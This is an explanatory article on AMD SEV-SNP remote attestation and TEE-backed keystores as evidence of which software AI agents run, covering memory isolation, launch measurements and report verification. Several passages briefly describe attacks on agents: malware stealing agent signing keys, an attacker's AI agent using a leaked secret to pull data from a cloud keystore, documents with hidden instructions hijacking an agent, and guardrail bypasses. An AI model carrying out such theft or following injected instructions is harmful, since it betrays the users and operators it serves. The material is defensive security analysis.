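# TEE-backed keystores and AMD SEV-SNP attestation as evidence of what software AI agents run on

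## What it takes to show an outsider which software an agent runs on

Remote attestation gives a distant party signed evidence of a computer's hardware and the software it loaded. AMD's server processors include a form of it called SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that whoever runs the physical server cannot read it, and signs a report of what was loaded into the virtual machine at launch. A keystore is a service or device that holds cryptographic keys and controls who may use them. If a keystore requires such a report before it lets a program use a key, each signature made with that key also provides some information about the software that requested it.

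This matters for AI agents because they hold and use credentials. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) defines an agent as a system driven by a large language model that carries out multi-step tasks by planning, calling outside tools, keeping a memory and working with other agents, with little or no human intervention.

### A valid signature from the wrong machine

A valid digital signature shows that the signer held the private key and that nobody altered the message afterwards, but it doesn't show what software the signer ran. Suppose that a company's purchasing agent signs payment requests with a private key, which it keeps secret, and a bank checks the signatures with the matching public key, which anyone may have. If malware copies the private key from the agent's disk, a different program, on a machine that the company never approved, can sign requests that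 pass the bank's check.

Payment systems for agents already work this way. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, authorizes agents through signed documents called mandates. Under version 0.2, according to the vendor Eco, the user signs an open mandate that includes the agent's public key and sets limits such as a budget and a list of payees. The agent later signs a closed mandate for each purchase with its private key, without asking the user again. Anyone who copied the private key and the open mandate could spend within the same limits until the mandate expired.

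Thieves have stolen such keys. The security firm Hudson Rock found a computer from which malware had copied the files of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, including the private key the device uses to sign messages. The malware had no component written for OpenClaw and copied files with promising names and extensions. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google's threat analysts saw thieves extend their searches to the configuration files of AI development tools, and that the analysts found one server with more than 23,800 stolen secrets.

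A conventional keystore checks only the requester's identity, so it does not close the gap. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes a case from Microsoft in which an attacker's AI agent found a leaked application secret on GitHub and used it to sign in as a legitimate service identity. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was pulling data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud keystore. To close the gap, a keystore would also have to check the machine's attestation report and make the key available only if the report passes.

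The gap exists even without theft. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, considers an operator who has told a regulator that its agent runs a particular audited model and keeps a signed log of its actions. If the operator secretly swaps the model, the log stays well formed and its signatures stay valid, because the software in question writes the log.

### The parties to an attestation

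A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, its digest. Changing one bit of the file changes the digest, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same digest, so a 48-byte digest can identify a whole operating system. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain party or device. Certificates form a chain when the key in one signs the next. A checker who trusts the key at the top can therefore trust a key at the bottom that it has never seen, such as the key in a particular AMD chip.

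The host is the physical server and the software that controls it. Part of that software, the hypervisor, creates and schedules virtual machines, called guests, each with its own operating system. The hypervisor can ordinarily read and change anything in a guest. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area that shields the code running in it from other software on the machine. A confidential virtual machine is a guest that runs entirely inside a TEE.

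*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as RFC 9334, gave the parties their usual names. The attester is the machine under examination, and it produces evidence, such as a signed attestation report. The verifier appraises that evidence using endorsements and reference values. Endorsements come from an endorser, typically the manufacturer, who vouches for the machine's ability to measure and sign. Reference values are the digests and version numbers the verifier should expect. The relying party receives the verifier's result and decides whether to pay, refuse or hand over a secret. For an agent on an AMD server, AMD is the endorser, and the reference values come from whoever built or reviewed the software. If the agent's operator supplies them, the verifier learns only that the machine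 loaded what the operator said it would load.

RFC 9334 describes two routes for the messages. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a result and shows it to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, who forwards it to a verifier. The bank in the example above fits neither model well. When a keystore releases a key against an attestation report, the keystore is the relying party, much like the manufacturer in one of RFC 9334's use cases, whose server sends the decryption key for a machine-learning model to devices that pass attestation. The bank receives only a signature, not the evidence, so it has to trust that the keystore applied a sound policy and that no copy of the key exists as an ordinary file elsewhere.

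According to a specification in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, attestation has a separate verifier because evidence can be complex and few relying parties could realistically appraise it themselves. The specification, which defines a common format for reference values, was still a draft in early 2026.

A system described in RFC 9334's terms need not use special hardware. Microsoft's *RFC 9334 (RATS) Architecture Alignment* (2025) maps the company's Agent Governance Toolkit onto the RFC's roles, but the toolkit's evidence is a challenge that the agent signs in software, so anyone who copied the agent's key could sign it too. The toolkit's endorsements are unsigned metadata.

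### Attesting a guest and attesting a host

An SEV-SNP attestation report describes one guest, not the host's operating system, the hypervisor or the other guests on the server. It also includes some facts about the platform, such as the versions of AMD's firmware and microcode and whether certain processor features are on. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) classes AMD's hardware and firmware and the guest itself as trusted. It classes the BIOS, the hypervisor, the device drivers, the cloud management software and every other virtual machine, confidential or not, as untrusted.

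AMD intentionally left the host out of what SEV-SNP measures. SEV-SNP lets a guest's owner avoid trusting the host, so there is little reason to measure it. The omission is serious for someone who wants to know what an operator runs on a server, because the operator could present a valid report for a guest with an approved agent and run an unapproved agent in another guest on the same server.

Attesting a host requires measuring how it boots. In RFC 9334's example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then does the same for the operating system's kernel. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component, can keep these measurements in registers whose final values depend on which components were measured and in what order, and it can sign those values on request. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM measures nothing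 by itself. Another component has to send it the measurements, and the verifier has to trust that component too.

Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA protect whole virtual machines, as SEV-SNP does, while Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application, which leaves less software inside the boundary to trust. With AWS Nitro Enclaves, AWS's own hypervisor measures the software and AWS controls the root of the certificate chain, so a verifier has to trust the cloud provider, which SEV-SNP's threat model treats as hostile. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) list this trust among their assumptions in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A plain TPM can attest a boot sequence but does not shield running code from the host.

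### Genuine hardware, loaded image, current state, good behavior

*AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, says attestation proves that an agent is "running specific, unmodified code in an uncompromised environment". This wording combines four claims that need different evidence: that the hardware is genuine, that the guest loaded a given image, that this image is still running, and that the software behaves well. An SEV-SNP report supports some of these claims much better than others.

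The signature on the report shows that the hardware is genuine, provided that the certificate chain ends at AMD's root key. The outsider must therefore trust AMD's manufacturing, its handling of keys and the firmware of the AMD Secure Processor, the separate processor on the chip that signs the reports. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes this as trading trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one. It also records that researchers broke the first generation of SEV-SNP processors by extracting the secret from which the signing keys derive, which is enough to forge reports.

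The launch measurement, a digest that the AMD Secure Processor computes over the guest's initial memory, is the evidence of which image was loaded. To interpret it, an outsider needs an expected value that someone has computed in advance from an identical build, and a different timestamp in one binary is enough to change the digest. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the guest's firmware, kernel, initial file system and kernel command line. It doesn't cover anything loaded later from a disk or the network, which may well include the agent and its model. The measured software can check what it loads later, if its developers built it to do so.

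Sokolov tried a version of this with an emulated TPM and put a stand-in digest for the model in one of the registers. When Sokolov changed that digest, the verifier reported a mismatch. If the register had held no digest for the model, the verifier would have had nothing to compare. Because the TPM was emulated, the experiment demonstrates the protocol but gives no assurance about real hardware.

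Launch evidence cannot show whether the same image is still running. If an intruder exploits a bug in the guest's kernel after launch, the launch measurement does not change, and a report from an hour later will show the same digest. Verifiers often send a nonce, a random number that the guest must include in its report, but this shows only that the report is new. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) accordingly describes a successful check only as evidence that the system "was launched with" approved software. Other research addresses attesting runtime properties, and *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) extends it for agents on high-performance computing clusters, proposing to attest whether an agent's observed actions stay within the bounds of its authorized job. That would be evidence about the agent's conduct, and it would depend on how much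 the observer can see.

An attestation report is weakest as evidence that an agent behaves well. The measurement identifies the software but doesn't show how good it is, so an image with a backdoor still gets a correct measurement. Jin and colleagues put a public guardrail, a program that screens an agent's responses, around a private agent in an AWS enclave so that users could verify that the guardrail had handled each response. In their simulated attacks, verification detected every change to the guardrail's code, the attestation and the response. But one of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 percent of the unsafe examples in their test, so proof that it had run was not proof that a response was safe. The agent also reached its language model through an external service outside the enclave, and users had to decide separately whether to trust that service.

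*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that an agent with proprietary code can prove that something ran, but attestation alone cannot show that the code has a desirable property unless the verifier can see it. To keep the code private, a language model inside a TEE can read it, score it and tie the score to the code's digest. The verifier then needs only the digest, but the score can be no more reliable than the model.

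### Who might want to defeat the evidence

An outside intruder starts without special access and gets in through leaked secrets, malicious inputs or software bugs. If a signing key exists only inside a TEE, malware has no key file on disk to copy. But SEV-SNP protects the guest from the host, not from an intruder who has taken over the guest's kernel. A document with hidden instructions that hijack the agent's planning poses a similar problem. The attacker doesn't need to copy the key in either case, because the guest will sign on the attacker's behalf.

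AMD designed SEV-SNP to defend against the host's operator. Powell writes that a hostile cloud provider might, for example, run a malicious hypervisor, attach malicious devices or alter the guest's image before launch. The operator can still switch the guest off and learn something from timing and memory access patterns, which Asad and colleagues place outside the threat model.

They also exclude invasive attacks by anyone with physical access to the machine, such as attaching equipment to the memory bus or disturbing the chip's voltage. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on current TEE designs, including TEE.Fail and Battering RAM. In the cloud, the company that operates the host usually also has physical possession of it, so the customer distrusts that company's hypervisor but trusts the company not to tamper with the running server.

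The last adversary is the agent's own operator, who chooses the software and may want to mislead others about it. Powell's account does not consider this adversary. There, the guest's owner receives the report, compares it with the expected measurements and decides whether to trust the guest with secrets, so the owner has no motive to deceive. A customer or regulator examining somebody else's agent is in a weaker position, because the operator who chose the image may have something to hide. The operator may not need to break anything to mislead them. Jin and colleagues note that a malicious developer can study a public guardrail, find inputs that get past it and still present a valid proof that the guardrail ran.

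If the operator also owns the server, it controls the host, has physical possession of the hardware and chooses the software. A cloud tenant may have good reason to set physical attacks aside, but they matter here because the party that would gain from a forged report has undisturbed access to the machine for as long as it likes. RFC 9334 allows a verifier to accept only particular devices in places it considers physically secure. To meet that condition, an agent on its operator's own server would probably have to move to a building that someone else controls.

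## How SEV-SNP separates a virtual machine from its host

A launch measurement records what a guest's memory held before the guest started. If the host could rewrite that memory after launch, or copy a signing key out of it, a verifier could learn very little from the measurement about the machine that now uses the key. What a verifier can conclude from an attestation report therefore depends on how well the processor prevents the host from reading or altering a running guest.

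AMD set out the design in its white paper *Strengthening VM Isolation with Integrity Protection and More* (2020), and warned on the cover that the descriptions are goals, not promises about finished products. AMD's programmer's manual (2021) gives the rules for the processor itself. A more recent account by Asad and colleagues, who write for the vendor Confidential.ai, is clearer than AMD's documents but differs from them in a few places, and some of these differences affect what a verifier can conclude.

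### Keys, memory and registers

The AMD Secure Processor is a small Arm microcontroller on the same silicon as the main processor cores. It has its own firmware and starts before the main cores. The hypervisor can send it commands, for example to launch a guest, but cannot read its internal state. For every new guest, the Secure Processor generates a random encryption key and loads it directly into the memory controllers, the circuits that move data between the chip and the server's memory. No software on the main cores can access the key.

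An engine in each memory controller encrypts data leaving the chip and decrypts it when it returns. Data in the chip's caches and registers is unencrypted. Each memory access carries a number that identifies the guest, and the controller uses this number to select the key, so a hypervisor that reads a guest's private memory gets only ciphertext. The encryption also depends on the physical address, so a block of ciphertext copied to another address decrypts to nonsense. According to AMD's overview of SEV, the first EPYC server processors had 15 keys and 128-bit encryption, while the EPYC 9004 generation has 1,006 keys and 256-bit encryption.

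A guest also has to communicate, so it marks each page of its memory (normally 4 kilobytes) as private or shared. Network packets and disk blocks ordinarily pass through shared pages, which the host can read and change. The guest must protect this traffic in software, using TLS for network connections and disk encryption for storage. For instance, when an agent sends a prompt to a language model on another server, SEV-SNP does not protect the prompt once it leaves private memory. With the EPYC 9005 generation, AMD added Trusted I/O, which lets a guest give a device such as a network card or an accelerator access to its private memory after the device has attested itself.

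Registers hold the values a program is working with, which may include parts of a key. AMD's original SEV, introduced in 2016, encrypted memory but left the registers readable by the hypervisor whenever the guest paused. SEV-ES (Encrypted State) fixed this in 2017. When the guest pauses, the processor saves the guest's registers to an encrypted area, stores a checksum to check them when the guest resumes, and replaces the values in the registers before the hypervisor runs.

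Hypervisors used to read those registers to find out what a guest wanted. Under SEV-ES and SEV-SNP, the processor instead raises an exception inside the guest, called #VC, and the guest's handler copies only the necessary values to a shared page. The guest then has to check the hypervisor's answers. In an example from AMD's white paper, a hypervisor gives the wrong size for a register save area, so the guest reserves too little memory, causing a buffer overflow.

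The Secure Processor can check such answers in advance and place them in a special page at launch. Asad and colleagues write that the launch measurement covers this page. According to the Linux kernel's *Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, the measurement does not cover the page's contents, although the Secure Processor checks them against its own policy. If the Linux account is right, a verifier cannot use the measurement to detect a change in those values.

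### What a host can do to memory it cannot read

AMD designed SEV and SEV-ES for a hypervisor it called "benign but vulnerable", meaning one that has exploitable bugs but does not set out to attack its guests. A hostile hypervisor could exploit its control over where a guest's memory sits. The guest uses its own addresses, and the hypervisor maintains nested page tables that map each one to a physical page in the server. Encryption hides the contents of those pages, but it does not stop the hypervisor from changing which page the guest gets or overwriting one.

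A purchasing agent might keep its remaining budget in memory. In a replay attack, the host copies the ciphertext of the page that holds the budget while the budget is full, then writes the copy back after the agent has spent the money. The key and the address haven't changed, so the old ciphertext decrypts correctly and the agent reads the full budget again. In a remapping attack, the host leaves the data in place and changes the nested page tables so that the guest's address leads to a different physical page.

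In an aliasing attack, the host maps two guest addresses to one physical page, so a write to either address silently changes what the guest reads at the other. In a corruption attack, the host overwrites a page with arbitrary bytes. The guest decrypts these bytes to values that the host can't choose, but those values may still crash the guest or put it into a state that an attacker can exploit.

AMD notes that none of this compromises a guest directly. The harm depends on how the guest's software behaves when it reads wrong data, which is hard to predict. But researchers turned these weaknesses into practical attacks on the earlier generations. Asad and colleagues cite one such attack, SEVered, which used remapping.

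Under SEV-SNP's integrity rule, a guest reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an exception. The rule must hold even if the hypervisor moves the page to disk in the meantime, so the Secure Processor stores an authentication tag with the page's guest address and checks both before the page returns to memory.

### The Reverse Map Table

The Reverse Map Table (RMP) has a 16-byte entry for each 4-kilobyte page of physical memory that a guest might use. The entry records who owns the page (a guest, the hypervisor or the Secure Processor), the guest address where the page belongs, and whether the guest has accepted it. The table is called "reverse" because it maps physical pages to guest addresses, the opposite direction from ordinary page tables. A table for 4 gigabytes of memory takes up just over 16 megabytes.

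The RMP sits in the server's ordinary memory, so it also needs protection from the hypervisor. At startup, host software fills the table with zeros and has the Secure Processor finish initializing it. After that, no software can write to the table directly, and the hypervisor and guests can change entries only through a few special instructions or the Secure Processor. All later checks depend on this initialization, and some attacks published since 2025 work by leaving the table uninitialized.

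At the end of address translation, the processor checks the RMP for every write, including the hypervisor's, and for every read that an SEV-SNP guest makes from its private memory. It does not check the hypervisor's reads, because encryption already protects the content. Devices that access memory directly go through a similar check. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that SEV-SNP reduces performance on third-generation EPYC processors by about 4 percent in a standard integer benchmark and 2 percent in server-side Java tests.

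If the hypervisor tries to write to a guest's page, the processor blocks the write and raises a page fault on the host's side. This prevents corruption and the simple form of replay. The processor also prevents aliasing, because the entry for each page holds only one guest address, so a second address that leads to the same page will not match.

Asad and colleagues explain the defense against corruption differently. They say corrupted ciphertext decrypts to garbage that fails the application's own integrity checks. AMD's mechanism is stronger because it blocks the write, so the guest's programs need no such checks.

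A guest's software may not learn of every attempt by the host to tamper with its memory. Under the rules in AMD's manual, an access to a page with the wrong owner or the wrong guest address returns control to the hypervisor, and the guest makes no progress. The guest receives an exception of its own only when it touches a page that it has not accepted. It never reads the wrong data in any of these cases, but the paper goes too far in claiming that page substitution, replay and remapping each trigger faults that the guest can catch. An auditor therefore can't infer from the absence of tampering in a guest's logs that the host never tried.

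### A remapping attempt, step by step

Checks on owner and address are not enough to stop remapping. A hypervisor has legitimate reasons to give a guest more memory, so it can create an entry with the right owner and address for a page of its choice. AMD therefore split assignment into two steps. The hypervisor assigns a page with the instruction RMPUPDATE, and the guest accepts it with PVALIDATE, which sets a Validated bit in the page's entry. The hypervisor cannot set this bit, and the hardware clears it whenever the hypervisor assigns or reassigns the page.

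Let A be a guest address, and let X and Y be two physical pages. An attempt to move A from X to Y then goes as follows:

1. The hypervisor uses RMPUPDATE to assign X to the guest at address A. The Validated bit for X is 0.
2. The guest runs PVALIDATE on A, and the hardware sets the bit for X to 1. The guest writes the agent's budget to A, and the ciphertext goes to X.
3. The hypervisor uses RMPUPDATE to assign Y to the same guest, also at address A. The bit for Y is 0, and the entry for X stays as it was.
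4. The hypervisor changes the nested page tables so that A leads to Y.
5. The guest reads A. The processor arrives at Y and checks its entry. The owner and the address match, but the Validated bit is 0, so the processor denies the read and raises a #VC exception in the guest.
6. The guest's handler finds that the guest had already validated A. An honest hypervisor would not have caused this exception, so the guest can shut itself down.

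If the handler treated the exception as routine and ran PVALIDATE on A again, X and Y would both have valid entries for the same guest address, and the hypervisor could switch A between them any number of times without causing another exception. It could send the agent's updates to Y and later direct a read to X, which would still hold the old budget. A guest must therefore never validate the same address twice.

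The RMP by itself ensures that each physical page maps to at most one guest address. The guest's software must ensure the converse, that each guest address maps to only one physical page, by never validating the same address twice. AMD suggests that a guest either validate all its memory at boot and then refuse to validate any more, except memory the host adds later, or keep a record of the addresses it has validated. A verifier who relies on SEV-SNP's memory integrity therefore also relies on the guest's kernel, or whichever component validates memory, to follow this rule.

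### Privilege levels inside a guest

An intruder who has taken over the guest's kernel is inside this boundary and can ordinarily read all of the guest's memory. SEV-SNP can optionally divide the guest into four virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs), with level 0 the highest. Each RMP entry for a guest's page holds separate read, write and execute permissions for each level. Software can use the RMPADJUST instruction to change the permissions of levels below its own, but it cannot grant a permission it lacks or raise its own permissions.

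Usually, a small trusted program called the Secure VM Service Module (SVSM) runs at level 0, and the operating system runs at a less privileged level. COCONUT is an open-source SVSM written in Rust. According to the Linux kernel's *AMD Memory Encryption*, PVALIDATE works only at level 0, so a kernel at a less privileged level must send a request to the SVSM to accept new pages. The hypervisor controls when each level runs, and it could return to the kernel without having run the SVSM. The kernel detects this by checking a flag that the SVSM clears when it finishes a request.

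An SVSM can also provide a virtual TPM, which is a TPM implemented in software. An intruder who exploits a kernel bug still cannot read the SVSM's memory, copy the virtual TPM's keys or rewrite its stored measurements. The intruder also cannot request an attestation report as level 0, because each level has its own key for communicating with the Secure Processor, and the SVSM erases the level 0 key from the page that holds these keys.

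Even with this protection, the compromised kernel can read any secret held by an agent running under it, and the intruder can presumably still request signatures from the virtual TPM. Omega, a design for running many agents in one confidential virtual machine, adds nested isolation between the agents.

Not every SEV-SNP guest has such a module. In guests without one, the operating system runs at level 0, so a kernel exploit gives an intruder full control of the guest. Microsoft's Azure uses its own trusted layer, called a paravisor, partly so that customers can run operating systems that have almost no support for SEV-SNP. A relying party concerned about compromised kernels has to find out which arrangement a guest uses, because SEV-SNP can be present in any of them.

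### What AMD excludes

AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always regain control of the server and forcibly terminate a guest, and SEV-SNP does not guarantee that a guest will run.

AMD makes the guest responsible for its own interfaces, so a bug in the guest's kernel or in the agent is as exploitable as on any other machine. AMD's own components also have to be correct. In *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*, Weerasena, Das and Mishra (2026), one of whom works for AMD, observe that architecture documents for such systems describe mechanisms but give no formal guarantees, and they build a mathematical model of SEV to check its properties. A model based on a specification can expose a flaw in the design, but a chip or its firmware may still depart from the specification.

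According to AMD, encryption can protect data when somebody removes the memory chips and analyzes them offline. In 2020, AMD excluded interference with the memory bus while the guest runs from the attacks SEV-SNP is meant to stop, arguing that such attacks were very complex and required considerable resources and local access. TEE.Fail and similar attacks have since weakened that argument. AMD's overview now lists mitigations for physical and side-channel attacks among the features of its EPYC 9006 generation, but gives no details.

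The timing and access patterns that a host can observe are side channels, which reveal information indirectly. Programs that share a processor's caches also leave traces in them. AMD offers optional protection for the branch predictor, a part of the processor that several known attacks exploit. For most other channels, it advises programmers to write sensitive code, such as cryptographic libraries, so that its behavior does not depend on secrets. The 2020 design also does not hide which program a guest is running. AMD reasoned that the data is typically more sensitive than the code, but this may not hold for a company that wants to keep its agent's software secret.

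AMD has since addressed one side channel in hardware. Memory encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. A hypervisor that watches a page can therefore tell when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier state, and researchers have used this to infer guest data in practical attacks on SEV. Ciphertext hiding, which AMD's overview lists among the additions in the EPYC 8005 generation, prevents the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. The platform has to enable this optional feature. A guest's owner can require it at launch, and Asad and colleagues note that the attestation report shows whether it is on. The side channel remains on older processors and on hosts where the operator has left the feature off.

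## How an attestation report is made, signed and checked

The Reverse Map Table protects a guest's memory once the guest has accepted it, but the hypervisor supplies the first pages and could load a different kernel from the one the guest's owner chose. SEV-SNP does not prevent this by default, but a verifier can use the launch measurement to detect the substitution afterwards.

### From an empty page to a running guest

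AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines the commands that a hypervisor uses to launch a guest:

1. The hypervisor gives the Secure Processor a page of memory for the guest's context, which will hold the guest's keys, policy and running digest. The Secure Processor encrypts this page, and the hypervisor cannot write to it.
2. With SNP_LAUNCH_START, the hypervisor passes on the guest's policy, and the Secure Processor begins a new digest.
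3. With SNP_ACTIVATE, the hypervisor has the Secure Processor load the guest's encryption key into the memory controllers.
4. With SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE, the hypervisor adds pages to the guest's memory, and the Secure Processor extends the digest for each page.
5. With SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH, the Secure Processor fixes the digest as the guest's launch measurement. Only now can the hypervisor run the guest.

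The firmware enforces this order. It rejects SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE once the launch is finished, so a hypervisor cannot use that command to add pages to a running guest. It also handles a guest's report requests only after the launch, so no report can contain an incomplete digest.

For each page, according to Asad and colleagues, the Secure Processor fills in a structure named PAGE_INFO and hashes it with SHA-384, a standard hash function with a 48-byte output. In simplified form, the digest after page n is

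Dₙ = SHA-384(Dₙ₋₁, SHA-384(contents of page n), guest address, page type, VMPL permissions)

where Dₙ₋₁ is the digest after the previous page and D₀ is a fixed starting value. The final digest therefore depends on every page and on the order in which the hypervisor loaded them.

A toy version with small numbers can be worked by hand. Let each page have a number for its contents and a number for its address, leave out the type and permissions, and replace SHA-384 with this rule, keeping only the last three digits of the result:

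new digest = 7 × old digest + 3 × contents + address

The digest starts at 0. The hypervisor loads the firmware (contents 12, address 1), then the kernel (contents 45, address 2), then the command line (contents 30, address 3).

| Launch | After page 1 | After page 2 | After page 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 37 | 396 | 865 |
| Kernel contents changed from 45 to 46 | 37 | 399 | 886 |
| Kernel moved from address 2 to address 7 | 37 | 401 | 900 |
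| Command line loaded before the kernel | 37 | 352 | 601 |

The third step starts from the second step's result, so each change to the second step also affects the third. In the last row, the guest's memory ends up exactly as planned, but the digest still differs.

Under the toy rule, a kernel with contents 44 at address 5 also gives 396 after the second page, so an attacker could load it and still get 865. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that give the same result under SHA-384.

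Because the measurement depends on the order, anyone who computes the expected value in advance has to reproduce the launch as well as the image. The tool sev-snp-measure computes it from the firmware, kernel, initial ramdisk, command line and number of virtual processors. Each virtual processor has its own page of initial register values, so an image launched with four processors has a different measurement from the same image launched with two. The builds must also be reproducible byte for byte.

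### What the digest covers

In a direct boot, the hypervisor supplies the Linux kernel instead of letting the guest's firmware find one on a disk. The measurement then covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial ramdisk (a small file system that the kernel uses while starting), the command line and the initial state of the processor, which includes the address of the first instruction. If the measurement left out that address, a hypervisor could load the right code and start it in the wrong place without changing the measurement.

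This coverage depends on the software that launches the guest. *SEV-SNP Platform Attestation Using VirTEE/SEV*, an AMD guide by Dewey and Gonzalez Villalobos (2023), told readers to use AMD's development versions of the firmware and of QEMU, the program that creates the virtual machine, if they wanted to validate the kernel, ramdisk or command line. A verifier should therefore find out how a provider launches its guests before assuming that a measurement includes the kernel.

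The measurement leaves out whatever the guest loads later and some of what is in its memory at launch. For pages of the "unmeasured" type, the digest includes the address but not the contents, so the guest has to overwrite these pages before it relies on them. The contents of the secrets page are also left out, because they include random keys for communicating with the Secure Processor that would make the measurement different at every launch.

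The CPUID page, the table of processor features that the Secure Processor checks in advance, belongs in this group too. In one passage Asad and colleagues count its contents as measured, but in another they agree with the Linux kernel documentation that the measurement leaves them out. A hypervisor that supplied this table in an ordinary page to avoid the Secure Processor's checks would change the measurement, because the measurement includes the page type. But the hypervisor can omit features from the table within AMD's limits, so two guests with the same measurement may have received different descriptions of their processor. According to the kernel documentation, the checked table helps only if the kernel uses it at every stage of booting.

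### The fields that carry evidence

A running guest requests a report by sending the Secure Processor an encrypted message. The hypervisor relays the message but cannot read or alter it, and a message counter prevents the hypervisor from replaying an old request. The Secure Processor returns a signed report of about one kilobyte. The fields below matter most to a verifier.

| Field | Who sets it | Content |
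|---|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT | Secure Processor | The launch measurement |
| POLICY | Guest's owner, through the hypervisor | Rules for the guest, such as whether the host may debug it |
| REPORT_DATA | Guest, at each request | Any 64 bytes |
| HOST_DATA | Hypervisor, at launch | A value that stays the same in all the guest's reports |
| VMPL | Secure Processor | The privilege level that requested the report |
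| CHIP_ID | Secure Processor | An identifier for the physical processor |
| Four TCB fields | Secure Processor and hypervisor | Versions of firmware and microcode |
| PLATFORM_INFO | Secure Processor | Whether certain features and checks are active |
| Two mitigation vectors | Secure Processor | Which security fixes were active at launch and which are active now |

The digest rule does not include POLICY, so an operator could launch an approved image with debugging allowed and MEASUREMENT would be the same as in production. The hypervisor could then have the Secure Processor decrypt the guest's memory, including any signing key in it. A verifier who compares only the measurement would accept this guest.

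The policy stays fixed for the guest's lifetime. Other bits in it can require ciphertext hiding, keep the guest on one processor socket or forbid simultaneous multithreading (SMT), in which two threads share a processor core. Asad and colleagues recommend considering a newer bit, PAGE_SWAP_DISABLE, which stops the hypervisor from using commands that relocate the guest's pages. AMD's January 2025 specification lacks this bit, so a verifier that requires it will reject guests on older firmware.

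POLICY describes the guest's requirements, and PLATFORM_INFO describes the server, including whether SMT, ciphertext hiding and Trusted I/O are on, and whether the server completed a startup check for memory modules that make two addresses lead to the same location. The mitigation vectors, new in version 5 of the report format, show whether fixes are active, which version numbers cannot show because a server may run firmware that includes a fix without having it active.

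A guest can use the 64-byte REPORT_DATA field to tie a report to a signing key, a network session or a longer document of claims. For example, a purchasing agent could generate a signing key, hash the public key together with a nonce from the verifier, and put the result in this field. According to AMD's specification, a valid signature proves that the field's contents came from the guest described in the report. Dewey and Gonzalez Villalobos fill the field with a fixed sentence in their sample code, which is harmless in a tutorial but gives no evidence that the report is fresh.

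The Secure Processor's signature also covers HOST_DATA, but this shows only that the hypervisor supplied the value at launch, and the value may be false. It becomes useful when the verifier already knows what it should be, or when measured software in the guest checks it.

The VMPL field matters when a guest runs a trusted module at level 0 and an ordinary operating system at a less privileged level. Both run in a guest with the same measurement, so the verifier can tell only from this field which of them requested the report. Since October 2024, AMD's specification has also let the hypervisor request a report about a guest, and the VMPL field identifies these requests too. A verifier should therefore check this field before treating REPORT_DATA as coming from the guest.

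### Four records of the firmware version

The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components whose failure would break SEV-SNP's guarantees. For the attestation report, AMD assigns security version numbers to the Secure Processor's bootloader, operating system and SNP firmware, and to the main cores' microcode. Together these numbers form a TCB version.

The report has four TCB version fields because a hypervisor can replace firmware while guests are running. In an example from AMD, a server starts with firmware 1.51.1 and the hypervisor provisionally installs 1.51.21. CURRENT_TCB then describes the new firmware, while COMMITTED_TCB still describes the old one, which the hypervisor can restore. Once the hypervisor commits the update, both fields describe the new firmware and the Secure Processor prevents a return to the old version. LAUNCH_TCB records the version in use when the guest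 started on the server.

REPORTED_TCB is the version from which the Secure Processor derived the signing key. The hypervisor can keep it at an older value after an update while customers fetch the new certificate. Verifiers set their minimum on this field because the signing key depends on it. According to AMD, firmware can compute the signing key for its own version and any earlier one. Compromised old firmware could write a false number into CURRENT_TCB, but it should not be able to sign with the key for a newer version.

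Asad and colleagues write that someone who knows the signing key for one version cannot compute the key for any other. This is compatible with AMD's statement if AMD is describing the firmware, which works from the chip's secrets, and they are describing an attacker who has only one version's signing key. If so, an attacker who controls the firmware may be able to sign for every older version, which is another reason to reject old versions.

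A verifier has to compare the components of a TCB version one by one. The version is stored in 64 bits, with the microcode version in the highest 8, so a program that compares whole values as integers gives the microcode priority over the other components. Suppose the minimum is bootloader 3, operating system 0, SNP firmware 10 and microcode 169. A server with bootloader 2 and microcode 170 would have the larger integer even though its bootloader is too old.

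AMD also changed the layout for its processors codenamed Turin, adding a fifth component in the lowest 8 bits. A verifier that applied the older layout to a Turin report would mistake this component for the bootloader and the bootloader for the operating system.

According to SecurityWeek, Google researchers reported a flaw in how AMD's processors verify microcode signatures. AMD said that a BIOS update and a reboot would enable attestation of the fix, so a guest could confirm from its report that the server had it. A relying party is protected against unpatched servers only if someone checks the report for the fix.

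### From AMD's root key to the report

The Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) signs the report. The Secure Processor derives it from secrets in the chip and from a TCB version, so each chip has a different VCEK for each version. AMD's certificate chain has three levels:

- The AMD Root Key (ARK) signs its own certificate and the certificate of the AMD Signing Key.
- The AMD Signing Key (ASK) signs the VCEK certificates for one processor family.
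- The VCEK signs attestation reports.

A VCEK's certificate includes the chip's identifier, so a verifier can tell whether two reports came from the same physical processor, or accept only reports from chips on a list. Some cloud providers do not want customers to identify their machines this way, so AMD offers the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK).

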